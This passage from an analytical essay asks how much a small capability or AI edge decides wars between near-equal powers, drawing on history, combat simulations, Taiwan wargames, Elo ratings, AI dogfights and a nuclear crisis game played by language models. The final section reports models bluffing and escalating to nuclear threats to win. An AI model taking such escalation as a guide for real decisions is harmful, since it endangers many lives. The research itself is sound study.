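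Biddle concludes that new technology has widened the gap between armies that have mastered the modern system and armies that haven't, but that results have changed surprisingly little when both sides have mastered it. This is the part of his theory most relevant to near-equal powers, because it implies that a modest technical edge matters least between two skilled opponents. It's hard to say whether the United States and China are both skilled in this sense, since China has not fought a major war since 1979.

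Some good evidence supports Biddle's theory. Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of his book, describes three cases that should have favoured theories based on numbers or technology. In 1918, the German army broke through British lines in Operation Michael, although the weapons of the time supposedly guaranteed a stalemate. In 1944, the British failed to break out of Normandy in Operation Goodwood despite having far more tanks and aircraft. The third case was the 1991 Gulf War. Biddle also used statistical tests and computer simulations, and the reviewer judged that his theory did better than its rivals every time.

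Choosing unfavourable cases makes the test stronger, but there are only three, and anyone judging how skilfully an army fought already knows whether it won. A 2005 review of *Military Power* describes the theory as the milder claim that force employment matters about as much as numbers and technology, in which case technology would still matter a good deal. AI could also weaken the modern system if it let an army find and hit dispersed soldiers under cover.

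### The 3-to-1 rule

According to an old planning rule, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through a prepared defence. Analysts disputed the rule in the 1980s, when they were debating whether the Soviet Union and its allies could overrun West Germany. The political scientist John Mearsheimer used it to argue that NATO's position was better than it looked, because the attackers would struggle to reach three to one in enough places. Joshua Epstein, a modeller at the Brookings Institution, objected that attackers had often won with much less. He proposed a model in which the defender can give up territory to reduce its losses.

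Mearsheimer replied that the rule concerns the points where an attacker tries to break through, not a whole front. Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel who had compiled data on hundreds of battles, thought the rule made sense only for combat power, meaning numbers adjusted for terrain, surprise, quality and similar factors. His version explains why attackers could win with fewer soldiers, but it's harder to disprove. If the adjustment includes everything that helps an attacker, any successful attack will be counted as having had enough combat power.

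The dispute matters here because a sharp threshold would make small advantages very important. If attackers nearly always failed at 2.9 to 1 and succeeded at 3.1 to 1, a 10% improvement could decide a battle. But attackers have often won at much lower ratios, which is evidence against such a threshold, at least when strength is measured by the number of soldiers.

The rule also has versions for casualties, and they disagree. The Dupuy Institute, which continues Dupuy's work, quotes a 1958 US Army manual in which losses are inversely proportional to combat power. An attacker with a three-to-one advantage would lose one soldier for every three the defender loses. In a version that RAND published in 1992, both sides lose the same fraction of their force at three to one if the defender has prepared positions in mixed terrain. If strength is counted in soldiers, the attacker then loses three soldiers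 for every one the defender loses, so the two versions differ by a factor of nine.

RAND's version implies a very large advantage for the defender. Under the square law, both sides lose equal fractions only when their fighting strengths are equal, so each defender must be nine times as effective as each attacker. Under the linear law, each must be three times as effective. If the attacker became 10% more effective, it would need 2.86 attackers per defender under the square law, or 2.73 under the linear law, instead of 3. If these figures are roughly right, being the defender is a far larger advantage than a small edge in AI.

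The US Army manual FM 6-0 gives planning ratios for different kinds of operation, but The Dupuy Institute says these have "no proven validity". It isn't clear whether the ratios refer to people, firepower or combat power.

Two equal armies can have very unequal forces in one place. Suppose each has 1,000 units spread evenly over ten sectors. If the attacker cuts its force in nine sectors from 100 units to 78, it can put 298 into the tenth and outnumber the defender there by almost three to one. This works only if the defender doesn't notice in time, so software that spotted the movement early could help the defender more than software that made its guns 10% more accurate.

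Dupuy also tried to measure the quality of troops. He calculated a battle's expected result from each side's numbers, weapons, terrain and posture, and compared it with the actual result. He called the difference the combat effectiveness value. He estimated that in western Europe during the Second World War, 100 German soldiers were as effective in combat as about 120 British or American ones.

If we treat that as a strength ratio of 1.2 and use Hwang's wartime estimate of *m*, 3.42, the Germans would win about 65% of otherwise even battles. This 20% edge is useful, and twice the 10% edge in the earlier examples, but Germany lost the war because its enemies had more of almost everything.

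The value of 1.2 includes the effects of anything that Dupuy's model left out. In an exchange with the historian Niklas Zetterling, The Dupuy Institute acknowledged that this includes logistics, and that a good logistics model might give the Germans a higher score. Both also expected diminishing returns from firing more artillery ammunition. A similar value for a future war would combine the effect of better AI with those of leadership, supply and morale, so historians would find it hard to isolate a 10% contribution from AI.

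### Radar and tanks in 1940

Two campaigns from 1940 show how differently near-equal powers can use similar equipment. Neither Britain nor Germany had much of a technological lead when the Battle of Britain began in July 1940. Both had developed radar by the mid-1930s, and some German sets were more advanced than the British coastal stations. Their best fighters were also closely matched.

Britain's advantage was the system Air Marshal Hugh Dowding had built around radar. Coastal stations detected aircraft over the sea, and volunteer observers tracked them over land. Both telephoned their reports to central rooms, where staff resolved conflicting sightings and plotted each raid on a map. Controllers then directed fighters to the raid by radio. Squadrons could wait on the ground until they had a target, so Britain did not have to use up fuel and pilots on constant patrols.

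A German intelligence report in August 1940 recognised that the British directed their fighters by radio but misunderstood the purpose, concluding that this would tie the fighters to their local bases. By the end of October, the British had lost about 1,000 fighters and the Germans at least 1,700 aircraft of all kinds.

Radar and fighter control helped Britain win, but so did fighting over its own territory. British pilots who parachuted to safety landed at home, while German fighters had fuel for only a few minutes over London. Early warning was also more useful to the side under attack. Better organisation gave Britain a temporary lead, because Germany could partly copy it and later built its own system of radar and fighter control against British bombers. Britain itself had taken about five years to get from its first radar demonstration, in February 1935, to a system that could fight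 a major air battle.

The French army had even less reason to fear a technical disadvantage in May 1940. Germany attacked with about 2,400 tanks, and France had more than 3,000. More than half of the German tanks were light models. France's heaviest tank in regular service, the Char B1 bis, had armour twice as thick as that of the best German tanks.

In 1940 Germany put its tanks in ten armoured divisions with their own infantry, artillery and engineers, and sent seven of these towards a short stretch of the River Meuse. German aircraft attacked the defenders. France distributed many of its tanks among infantry units. Radios let German commanders change direction quickly, but many French tanks had none. In most French tanks the commander also had to load and fire the gun. German troops crossed the Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

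Luck played a large part in this too. Long columns of German vehicles were stuck on narrow roads in the Ardennes forest, where a determined air attack could have done enormous damage. The French commander had sent his main reserve army towards the Netherlands, away from the Ardennes. Most German planners had expected a long war of attrition. With the same tanks and tactics, the offensive might have failed if a few decisions had gone differently.

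Both campaigns show that similar technology doesn't guarantee similar forces in the field, and that organisation can differ greatly even between advanced industrial countries. They don't show what a small technical edge would have achieved if both sides had been equally well organised. Historians also return to 1940 because its results were surprising, so those results shouldn't be treated as typical. For most of the First World War, similarly equipped armies produced a stalemate.

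### Why the record can hide the effect of capability

Too few wars have been fought for researchers to detect the effect of a small edge. The Correlates of War project, which compiles CINC, counts about 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Suppose a researcher could find battles in which one side was exactly 10% stronger. To have an 80% chance of detecting the edge's effect at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need about 140 independent battles if *m* = 5, and about 3,500 if *m* = 1. Even the largest collections of battles contain only a few hundred, and very few involve an edge of exactly that size.

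Poor measurement matters most when two countries are nearly equal in strength. An error of 30% rarely changes which country looks stronger when one is three times as strong as the other, but it often does when the real difference is only 10%.

States also choose which wars to fight. A government that expects to lose will often concede, so the most predictable wars tend not to happen. When a country fights an opponent that looks twice as strong, it may have an advantage that the data don't include, such as better troops or easily defended mountains. If such advantages make the two sides equal, each is equally likely to win, and the record will seem to show that having twice the resources made no difference. Selection also affects the record of battles within a war, because commanders attack where they think they are strong and retreat where they are weak.

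It's hard to tell how large this bias is. A simple analysis in *The Balance of Power and War*, covering pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014, finds that military confrontations are less likely between countries of unequal power, which fits the idea that weaker countries avoid hopeless fights. The analysis also finds that more powerful countries start more confrontations, and that doubling a country's relative power raises its odds of starting one by about 6%.

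These results could both be true, although the chapter presents them as contradictory. Stronger countries might start most confrontations even if unequal pairs of countries have fewer in total. Both effects are tiny in practice, so measured power has little influence on who fights. Unmeasured advantages that governments know about could still have a large influence.

*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (Kenkel and Ramsay, 2025) addresses this selection problem more directly. It models crisis bargaining and fighting together, and estimates each country's "force multiplier" from both the escalation and the outcomes of disputes, so crises that end without a war also provide evidence about strength. The estimates depend on the bargaining model being right, but ignoring the crises that ended peacefully also requires assuming that the wars that happened are representative.

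Two quite different explanations can produce the same weak correlation between capability and victory near parity. In one, luck matters so much that *m* is only 1. In the other, *m* is 10, but the measures are bad: the true difference in strength between near-equal powers is typically about 10%, and the typical measurement error is about 30%. This original calculation compares them:

| | Mostly luck (*m* = 1, accurate measures) | Mostly capability (*m* = 10, poor measures) |
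|---|---|---|
| Chance that a side which looks 10% stronger wins | 52% | 52% |
| Chance that a side which really is 10% stronger wins | 52% | 72% |

Historical data on who won would look almost the same in both cases. But a country that improved its forces by 10% and changed nothing else would gain 2 percentage points in the first case and 22 in the second.

A weak correlation is therefore a good reason not to start a war over a small measured advantage, but not a good reason to think a real improvement would be worthless. Carroll and Kenkel's success with the same data makes pure luck a less plausible explanation, and Biddle's work suggests that much of the capability missing from the measures is in how armies fight. Neither shows how much better AI would change the odds of winning. Finding out would require improving one side's AI while keeping everything else the same, and no past war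 provides that comparison.

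## Simulations and wargames that vary one side's capability

Analysts can use simulations to make a comparison that history doesn't allow. They run a scenario, change only one side's capability, run it again and compare the results. In a computer simulation, a program moves the units and works out which shots hit. In a wargame, people make at least some of the decisions, and rules or software determine the losses.

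If two runs differ only in one side's capability, any difference in the result must come from that change or from luck. This makes the effect of capability much easier to isolate than it is in past wars. But the result describes a war that follows the designer's rules, which may leave out whatever would matter most in a real one.

### Refighting the battle of 73 Easting

In the Battle of 73 Easting, on 26 February 1991 during the Gulf War, American cavalry with 68 armoured vehicles attacked a larger Iraqi Republican Guard force in a sandstorm. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to enemy fire.

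Researchers recorded the battle in unusual detail, tracking each vehicle and infantry team minute by minute. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, used the records to recreate the battle in a combat simulation called Janus. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) used these simulations to examine why American losses were so low.

The runs he reported changed two American technologies. One was the thermal sights on the M1A1 tank, which let crews see through the sandstorm. The other was the equipment that suppressed Iraqi air defences and gave the Americans and their allies control of the sky. The runs also corrected two Iraqi errors, badly prepared positions and a failure to warn the main force of the coming attack. A final run made the American advance less skilful.

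| Run | US technology | Iraqi errors | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| A | Thermal sights and air supremacy | None | Almost 50 |
| B | Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| C | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions | About 2 |
| D | Air supremacy only | Poor positions | 39 |
| E | Air supremacy only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
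| F | Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| G | Both, but with a strung-out formation | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis made neither error, the Americans lost over 70% of their vehicles despite having all their technology. Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30.

Each technology's advantage depended on an Iraqi error. The Iraqis had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles didn't stop American tank rounds, and they showed the Americans where to shoot. Thermal sights gave the M1A1 a potential range advantage of more than 1,600 metres in the storm. In the simulation that corrects this error, Iraqi tanks stay below ground level until their own crews see a target, so the Americans have nothing to shoot at from long range and the fight begins at a distance where both sides can see.

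Air supremacy had a less direct effect. Weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to stay out of their vehicles and run to shelters when they heard explosions. They had no warning of a ground attack, so many were out of their vehicles when the American tanks arrived. One radio message from an outpost would have given them time to get back in.

Correcting the positions alone added three vehicles to American losses, and correcting the warning alone added almost none. Correcting both added about 48, because either error was enough to ruin the defence. Biddle calls this a synergy between technology and skill. The effect is stronger than multiplication, which is how people often describe it. Better positions alone multiplied American losses by 2.5 and a warning alone by about 1, so if the two effects had simply multiplied, the Americans would have lost about five vehicles instead of 50.

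It is also hard to tell from the table what a technology is worth by itself, because its value depends on the defender. Thermal sights saved 14 American vehicles when the Iraqis made both errors (runs E and base), but 37 when the Iraqis had been warned (runs D and C). They saved more against the better defender because the warning had cancelled the benefit of air supremacy, and the sights had to make up for it.

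The list doesn't include the run needed to support Biddle's claim that new technology changes little between equally skilled armies, one in which the Iraqis make no errors and the Americans lose their technology. Without it, we can't tell how much the technology helped against a skilled defender. The Americans had only about 18 vehicles left in run A, so removing their technology couldn't have raised their losses by much more than that, compared with 38 against the error-prone Iraqis. But the difference is partly due to the Americans running out of vehicles to lose, and their technology could have caused most of the 30 Iraqi losses.

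There are other reasons for caution. By default, crews in Janus perform to American standards, so even the base case overstates the ability of the Iraqis, who also shot badly and maintained their vehicles poorly. The vehicles followed nearly the same routes in every run, whereas a real commander who had lost 20 vehicles might have stopped. An American officer who fought in the battle said he would have used the same plan in every variant, but he was describing his initial plan. The US Army's own simulations also gave different results for better Iraqi positions, because they used a simpler kind of trench that left the turrets exposed.

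Biddle also has evidence beyond computer simulations. At the US Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1 tanks have fought hundreds of mock battles against a resident force that plays the enemy with simulated Soviet T-72s, and the resident force almost always wins. In the Gulf War, US Marines with tanks from the 1960s, mostly without thermal sights, lost fewer tanks than the Army did. These cases support the claim that skill can outweigh a large gap in equipment, although the resident force has the advantage of knowing the ground.

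The most useful finding for AI is that a technology's value depends on how the opponent fights. Target-finding software that is 10% better at spotting exposed vehicles could help a lot against an opponent that leaves its vehicles exposed and hardly at all against one that doesn't. However, Biddle's simulations switched whole technologies on and off and never tested a 10% improvement. The Americans' real advantage was also far larger than we'd expect from a lead of a few months in AI models.

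### How a larger force can lose

Most combat modellers claim only that they can use their models to judge which of two options is better, not to predict exactly what will happen in a war. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997) points out that even comparing options requires a monotonic model, in which giving one side more combat power never makes its result worse.

Some models fail this test. In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, the RAND report behind that article, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) traced the problem to rules that send reinforcements according to the state of the battle. In their very simple simulation, such rules often made a side do worse after it gained strength.

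Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, gives the full rules. Two forces, Red and Blue, fight under Lanchester's square law, and each Blue soldier is four times as effective as each Red one. Both sides can call up to five blocks of 300 reinforcements, which take 70 time steps to arrive. These are the conditions that trigger each decision:

| Decision | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
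| Call reinforcements | Red outnumbers Blue by 4 to 1 or more, or Blue is below 80% of its initial force | Red outnumbers Blue by 2.5 to 1 or less, or Red is below 80% of its initial force |
| Withdraw | Red outnumbers Blue by 10 to 1 or more, or Blue is below 70% of its initial force | Red outnumbers Blue by 1.5 to 1 or less, or Red is below 70% of its initial force |

The following original calculation uses Vinyard's settings, in which each side can have one block on the way at a time. Blue starts with 350 soldiers and Red with either 870 or 880.

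With 870 soldiers, Red outnumbers Blue by slightly less than 2.5 to 1, so it calls for reinforcements immediately. All 300 arrive at step 70, giving Red about 1,124 soldiers against Blue's 321. Blue then loses soldiers quickly. It falls below 80% of its initial force at step 147 and calls for reinforcements, due at step 217. At step 214, three steps before they are due, Blue falls below 70% and withdraws, so Red wins.

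With 880 soldiers, Red outnumbers Blue by slightly more than 2.5 to 1, so it doesn't call for help. Blue loses soldiers more slowly this time, and it calls its reserves at step 174. When they arrive at step 244, Blue still has 254 soldiers, above the 245 at which it would give up. The reserves bring Blue to 554 against Red's 737. Red's advantage is now below 1.5 to 1, so Red withdraws and loses.

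Red loses the battle with ten extra soldiers because they make it look strong enough to fight without reinforcements. If Red starts with 1,150 soldiers, it wins again, even without reinforcements, because it wears Blue down before Blue's reinforcements can arrive.

An analyst who ran the model once with 870 soldiers and once with 880 would conclude that Red should send fewer troops. One who compared 880 with 1,150 would conclude that more troops are decisive. Both would have reported the model's results correctly but learned little about the value of a soldier. A test of a 10% improvement in software can mislead in the same way, because the runs with and without the improvement may fall on opposite sides of a trigger.

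Dewar and colleagues related this behaviour to mathematical chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they change the result. In Vinyard's version, even the way a computer rounds numbers could eventually change the outcome. With Blue fixed at 450 soldiers, the winner switches back and forth many times as Red's initial force rises from 700 to 1,800. With Blue fixed at 900, Red starts winning at about 2,800 and keeps winning above that, so an analyst who tested only this case would miss the problem.

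Vinyard searched the model much more widely, generating 144 maps of who wins as one kind of setting varies for both sides. He found non-monotonic regions in 78 of them. Among the maps that varied the two sides' fighting effectiveness, 94% had such regions. These figures apply to one small model near its original settings, so they aren't estimates of how often larger models fail. Vinyard does describe a similar problem in a larger model, the US Army's Vector-in-Command, where analysts checked the code and data and found nothing wrong with either.

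Modellers disagreed about how much this problem mattered. Vinyard cites one critic, Cooper, who showed that a small change to the rules, making a side count its reserves before deciding to withdraw, removed the problem from the case he examined. In the example above, Blue gives up when 300 fresh soldiers are three steps away, which no competent commander would do if he knew they were coming.

This is a good objection to that rule, but the general problem remains. Real commanders also wait too long to ask for help when they feel strong, and retreat without knowing that help is close. Some of the strange behaviour may be a fault in the model and some may be true of war, and we can't tell which is which from the model's output.

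Adding randomness can reduce non-monotonicity if the modeller does it carefully. Vinyard let the settings vary slightly and ran each starting position 1,000 times. Letting fighting effectiveness vary reduced his measure of non-monotonicity by about four orders of magnitude on average, and produced a map on which each side's chance of winning changed fairly smoothly. Other choices increased the measure by up to two orders of magnitude. Lucas (1997) similarly found in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* that the amount and placement of randomness can greatly affect the results.

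### Wargames of a war over Taiwan

Human players don't follow fixed triggers, and they can respond to politics and surprise in ways that are hard to program. In the best-known recent public wargames, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most scenarios, but they lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, *The First Battle of the Next War*, 2023).

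The designers varied their assumptions between runs, using five types of scenario, according to the University of Navarra's *Conflict in the Strait of Taiwan*. The base type used the values the designers thought most likely. The other four were a pessimistic type, an optimistic type, one in which Taiwan stood alone, and one called "Ragnarok", after the end of the world in Norse myth.

Cancian and colleagues found that China won when Taiwan fought alone, and concluded that a successful defence depended on four conditions. Taiwan's troops had to hold the line, and American forces had to join the fighting directly and early. The United States also needed to use its bases in Japan and to have enough long-range missiles to hit the Chinese fleet from outside China's defences.

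None of the four conditions represents AI capability. Two are mainly government decisions, and a third depends on how well Taiwan's army fights. The fourth, on missiles, is partly technical but depends mostly on how many the United States has bought. Better software could make each missile more likely to hit, which we could treat as having a few more missiles. Given these results, Japan's decision about American bases could easily matter more than a 10% improvement in any country's AI.

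But the games can't show that AI is unimportant, because their designers didn't set out to vary it. AI would affect a game like this through numbers such as the share of incoming missiles that a ship intercepts or the time a headquarters needs to order a strike. If those numbers stay the same for both sides in every run, the results can't show how much improving one of them would matter.

CSIS later ran a wargame of a Chinese blockade, in which Chinese ships board or stop merchant vessels bound for Taiwan. Mark Cancian described 26 runs of the game when CSIS presented the study in 2025, according to the event transcript, *Report Launch*. A blockade tests the effect of a small edge in AI even less directly than an invasion does. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so the result depends heavily on its stocks, on whether merchant crews will sail and on whether the United States will escort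 them.

Twenty-four or 26 runs is a lot for a wargame that needs expert players, but very few for measuring a small effect. Suppose a designer plays 12 games with equal forces and 12 in which one side's forces are 10% better, and the improvement raises that side's real chance of winning from 50% to 62%. The designer would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. To have an 80% chance, the designer would need about 280 games of each kind. If the better forces raised the chance of winning only to 52%, as they would with a decisiveness parameter of 1, the designer would need about 6,900 of each kind.

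Large effects are much easier to detect than small ones. If a side nearly always wins with bases in Japan and nearly always loses without them, a handful of games is enough to show that the bases matter. The Taiwan games can reveal effects of that size but are not reliable measurements of subtler ones.

The number of runs also overstates the amount of independent evidence. The same designers made all 24 invasion games, so a mistaken assumption about missile defence would affect all of them in the same direction. Players who return for a second game have learned from the first. Players also know that nobody will die if they gamble, which could make them more aggressive than a real government, or at least more willing to continue after losing two aircraft carriers.

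### What a good test of a small AI edge would involve

Published studies that change only the quality of one side's AI seem rare, but the problems above suggest most of the design for a good one.

Modellers first have to turn "better AI" into specific changes. Ten per cent better target-finding might mean that a drone finds a hidden vehicle in 9 minutes instead of 10, and better guidance might raise the share of hits from 50% to 55%. They then need to run the simulation with each change separately and with all of them together. Biddle found that thermal sights and air supremacy partly replaced each other, which he would have missed if he had only changed both at once.

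Most of the other inputs are uncertain too, so the analyst should give each a range instead of a single value. Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible. Vinyard calculated that testing two values for each of his small model's 18 settings, using the same method he used to map the others, would take about 18 trillion runs and 249 years on his computer. Computers are far faster now, but serious combat models can have thousands of settings.

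To avoid this, he used Latin hypercube sampling. The analyst divides each setting's range into equal slices, say 16, and draws 16 combinations so that every slice of every setting appears exactly once. A few hundred combinations can cover a large model fairly evenly. This will miss some odd regions, but it is much better than changing one setting at a time from a single starting point.

For each combination, the analyst would run the scenario many times with and without the AI improvement. It helps to use the same random numbers in both versions, so that the same storm arrives on the same day and the same ship breaks down in both. This removes much of the luck from the comparison and reduces the runs needed. Some random events should affect a whole force at once, for the reason given earlier about drones that share software.

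Then both sides have to adapt, which the simulated vehicles at 73 Easting could not. Suppose Red gets a better target-finder, and Green can either keep its trucks on the main roads or disperse them. These figures for Red's chance of winning are made up:

| | Green uses the roads | Green disperses |
|---|---|---|
| Before Red's upgrade | 50% | 54% |
| After Red's upgrade | 62% | 55% |

Before the upgrade, Green uses the roads, because dispersing slows its supplies. If the analyst keeps Green's plan fixed, the upgrade appears to gain Red 12 percentage points. But Green would do better to disperse after the upgrade, which cuts Red's gain to 5 points. If the upgrade made Red's force 10% stronger, Green's change of plan would lower the effective *m* from about 5 to about 2. The analyst should report both results and how long Green takes to change its plan, because Red has the larger advantage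 until then.

Adaptation can also help the stronger side. Red could change its plan to make better use of the target-finder, which might recover some of what it lost. A computer can search for good plans for both sides by playing them against each other repeatedly, but it may find plans that exploit a flaw in the simulation and would fail in a real war. Experienced officers would need to review the winning plans and reject the unrealistic ones.

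The analyst should also search for thresholds, because an average over all the runs can hide them. In the missile salvos described earlier, a 10% edge made no difference when defences were weak but a large difference when they stopped most of a salvo. A study that averaged these cases would report a moderate benefit that neither kind of fleet would get. Raising Red's capability in small steps, from equal to perhaps 30% better, would show where the result changes quickly. The analyst should then check what causes each jump. One that occurs because a side runs out of interceptors could easily happen in a real battle, while one that occurs because a commander ignores nearby reserves is probably a product of the simulation's rules.

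A few wargames with good players can reveal responses that a simulation's programmers didn't think of, and the simulation can then test those responses thousands of times. Some researchers have used language models as players in crisis games. This makes it practical to run many more games, but the results then also depend on how the language models behave.

The hardest part is finding realistic numbers for the AI. *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a report from June 2025, found that the US Defense Department lacks tools to predict how accurate military algorithms will be. Designers who don't know how often software will recognise a camouflaged tank in bad weather, against an enemy trying to fool it, have to guess. Suppose they think it will be right about 80% of the time but can't rule out 70% or 90%. The top of that range is 29% better than the bottom, so their uncertainty about one side's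 software is much larger than the 10% advantage they want to study.

Analysts could still calculate how much more accurate Red's software would have to be than Green's to raise Red's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and check whether that figure holds across the plausible range of the other assumptions. If Red's software needs to be only 2% more accurate, even a small lead could matter a lot, but if it needs to be 40% more accurate, a lead of a few months probably isn't enough. Engineers could then test the two sides' software, or reasonable copies of it, to see whether the gap in accuracy is that large.

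## Contests between AI systems of nearly equal strength

Contests between AI systems can partly isolate the effect of a difference in capability, because organisers can give both sides the same aircraft, information and rules, and repeat the contest until luck averages out.

### What a rating measures

The usual scale for such contests comes from chess. The physicist Arpad Elo designed it for human players, and programmers now also use it to rank chess engines, Go programs and language models. If A's rating is *d* points higher than B's, A's expected score per game is

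*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If there are no draws, a side rated 50 points higher wins 57% of games, and one rated 100 points higher wins 64%. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the gap between the actual score and the expected one. With a multiplier of 20, a player rated 100 points above an opponent gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a defeat. Over many games, the ratings settle near values that predict the results.

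Elo's formula is the contest function in a different notation, with 10^(*d*/400) in place of *x*^*m*. A rating therefore combines strength and decisiveness inseparably. An 83-point lead could mean that one side is 10% stronger in a contest where *m* = 5, or 61% stronger in one where *m* = 1.

Estimating *m* requires a separate measure of strength, such as thinking time for chess engines. Engine programmers have traditionally found that doubling thinking time adds very roughly 50 to 100 points. At that rate, 10% more time adds only 7 to 14 points and raises the expected score from 50% to 51% or 52%, which puts *m* for computing time below 1. Better software can add far more. Stockfish, a leading engine, gained roughly 100 points on ordinary hardware when its developers added a small neural network in 2020.

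Because a draw counts as half a win, an expected score of 64% could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The best chess engines draw most games that start from a balanced position, so tournament organisers often choose openings that favour one side. If two armed forces with excellent defensive software also tended towards stalemate, the better one would rarely lose but wouldn't often win either.

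### How small edges add up

These are the chances that different rating leads give in the earlier example of a campaign with 101 independent engagements:

| Rating lead | Chance of winning one engagement | Chance of winning most of 101 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 17 points | 52.4% | 68% |
| 35 points | 55% | 84% |
| 50 points | 57% | 93% |
| 100 points | 64% | over 99% |

When drones share software, the outcomes of their engagements are no longer independent. Suppose all of A's drones run the same program, and A wins 70% of engagements if the weather, terrain and jamming in a particular war suit that program, but 40% if they don't. When the two cases are equally likely, A still wins 55% of engagements on average. But its chance of winning most of the 101 engagements falls from 84% to 51%, because the result now depends almost entirely on whether the conditions suit the program.

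A software update might help. If A's engineers find the problem after 20 engagements, they can correct it in every drone at once, which is much faster than retraining an army, though B's engineers can do the same.

Early results can also affect later ones. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) compared 1,200 games between leading engines with 1,200 between grandmasters. In both groups, games that ended in a win began to diverge from drawn games before the position was at its most complicated.

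Hirshleifer's idea that success breeds success implies that one side will dominate, but early luck could easily make it the weaker side. If a military campaign works this way, a small edge has less time to add up. Suppose whichever side wins most of the first 11 engagements goes on to win the campaign. A side with a 55% chance of winning each engagement would then win the campaign only 63% of the time.

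### Dogfights in simulation and in the air

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held a tournament called the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams wrote software to fly simulated F-16s in close combat with guns. The aircraft were identical, so the tournament was a fairly direct test of the software.

The teams' programs fought one another in a round-robin, and the best four went on to a knockout stage. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin, a large defence contractor, in the final. Heron's program then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in the simulator and won 5–0. It relied heavily on accurate gun shots while the two aircraft flew towards each other, a tactic that safety rules restrict in human training.

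A side that wins 55% of fights would win five in a row about 5% of the time, so five straight wins are not conclusive evidence of a large advantage. Lockheed's program, which lost the final, also beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course in match play. Because two AI pilots may both beat the same expert, their results against a person are a poor measure of the gap between them.

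Each program received its opponent's exact position and movement. Real pilots have to work these out from imperfect sensors, which an opponent can try to fool. The simulation also had no missiles, which decide most modern air combat.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved this kind of software to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it and make it behave like other aircraft. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, under AI control, it fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots were on board the X-62A but, according to DARPA, didn't have to take over during the dogfights. The flights showed that AI could fight safely in a real aircraft, but DARPA didn't publish the score, so outsiders can't tell how well it fought.

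Later work covers fights at longer range. DARPA began a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements to develop software for several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI agent in a Gripen E fighter, including against another real Gripen. In early 2026 the US Air Force was testing mission software from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI on two prototype uncrewed fighters built by other companies.

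The Air Force wants a common interface so that it can change the software without redesigning the aircraft. That would let it field better piloting software sooner and more easily replace a program that turned out to be worse than the enemy's. None of these projects has produced public results from a long series of real flights between two AI pilots, so we can't estimate *m* for air combat from them.

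### Language models in a nuclear crisis

A contest between national leaders depends on threats and bluffs as well as skill. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games in all.

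On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. There were 30 possible actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither player could see the other's choice before making its own. A side won outright if its lead in territory reached 5 points. Otherwise the game continued for up to 40 turns, though 12 of the 21 games had an earlier deadline.

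These are the results between different models, with the first-named model's wins first:

| Pairing | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 | 3–3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against Gemini 3 Flash | 3–0 | 2–1 | 5–1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash against GPT-5.2 | 1–0 | 2–3 | 3–3 |

Claude Sonnet 4 won 67% of its games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini won 33%. Claude won most often even though its general abilities were the weakest. It was about seven months older than its rivals, which did better on most standard tests of coding and science.

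Winning 8 of 12 games could be luck, since a model with an even chance in every game would win at least that many about 19% of the time. The effect of deadlines is somewhat clearer. GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a contrast at least that large would occur about 6% of the time. But no scenario was played both with and without a deadline, so other differences between the scenarios could have caused the contrast.

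The game's rules explain much of the pattern. Apart from special limits on strategic nuclear threats, the side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, so a cautious player loses ground almost automatically. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost every time, although it had on average 57% of the two sides' combined nuclear strength.

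GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won outright.

Payne concludes that military capability didn't help players whose opponents believed they wouldn't use it. This fits the way the game awards territory, but it's harder to apply to real crises, where escalating is a much less reliable way to gain land and could kill millions of people. Accidents also mattered, because the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks happened this way.

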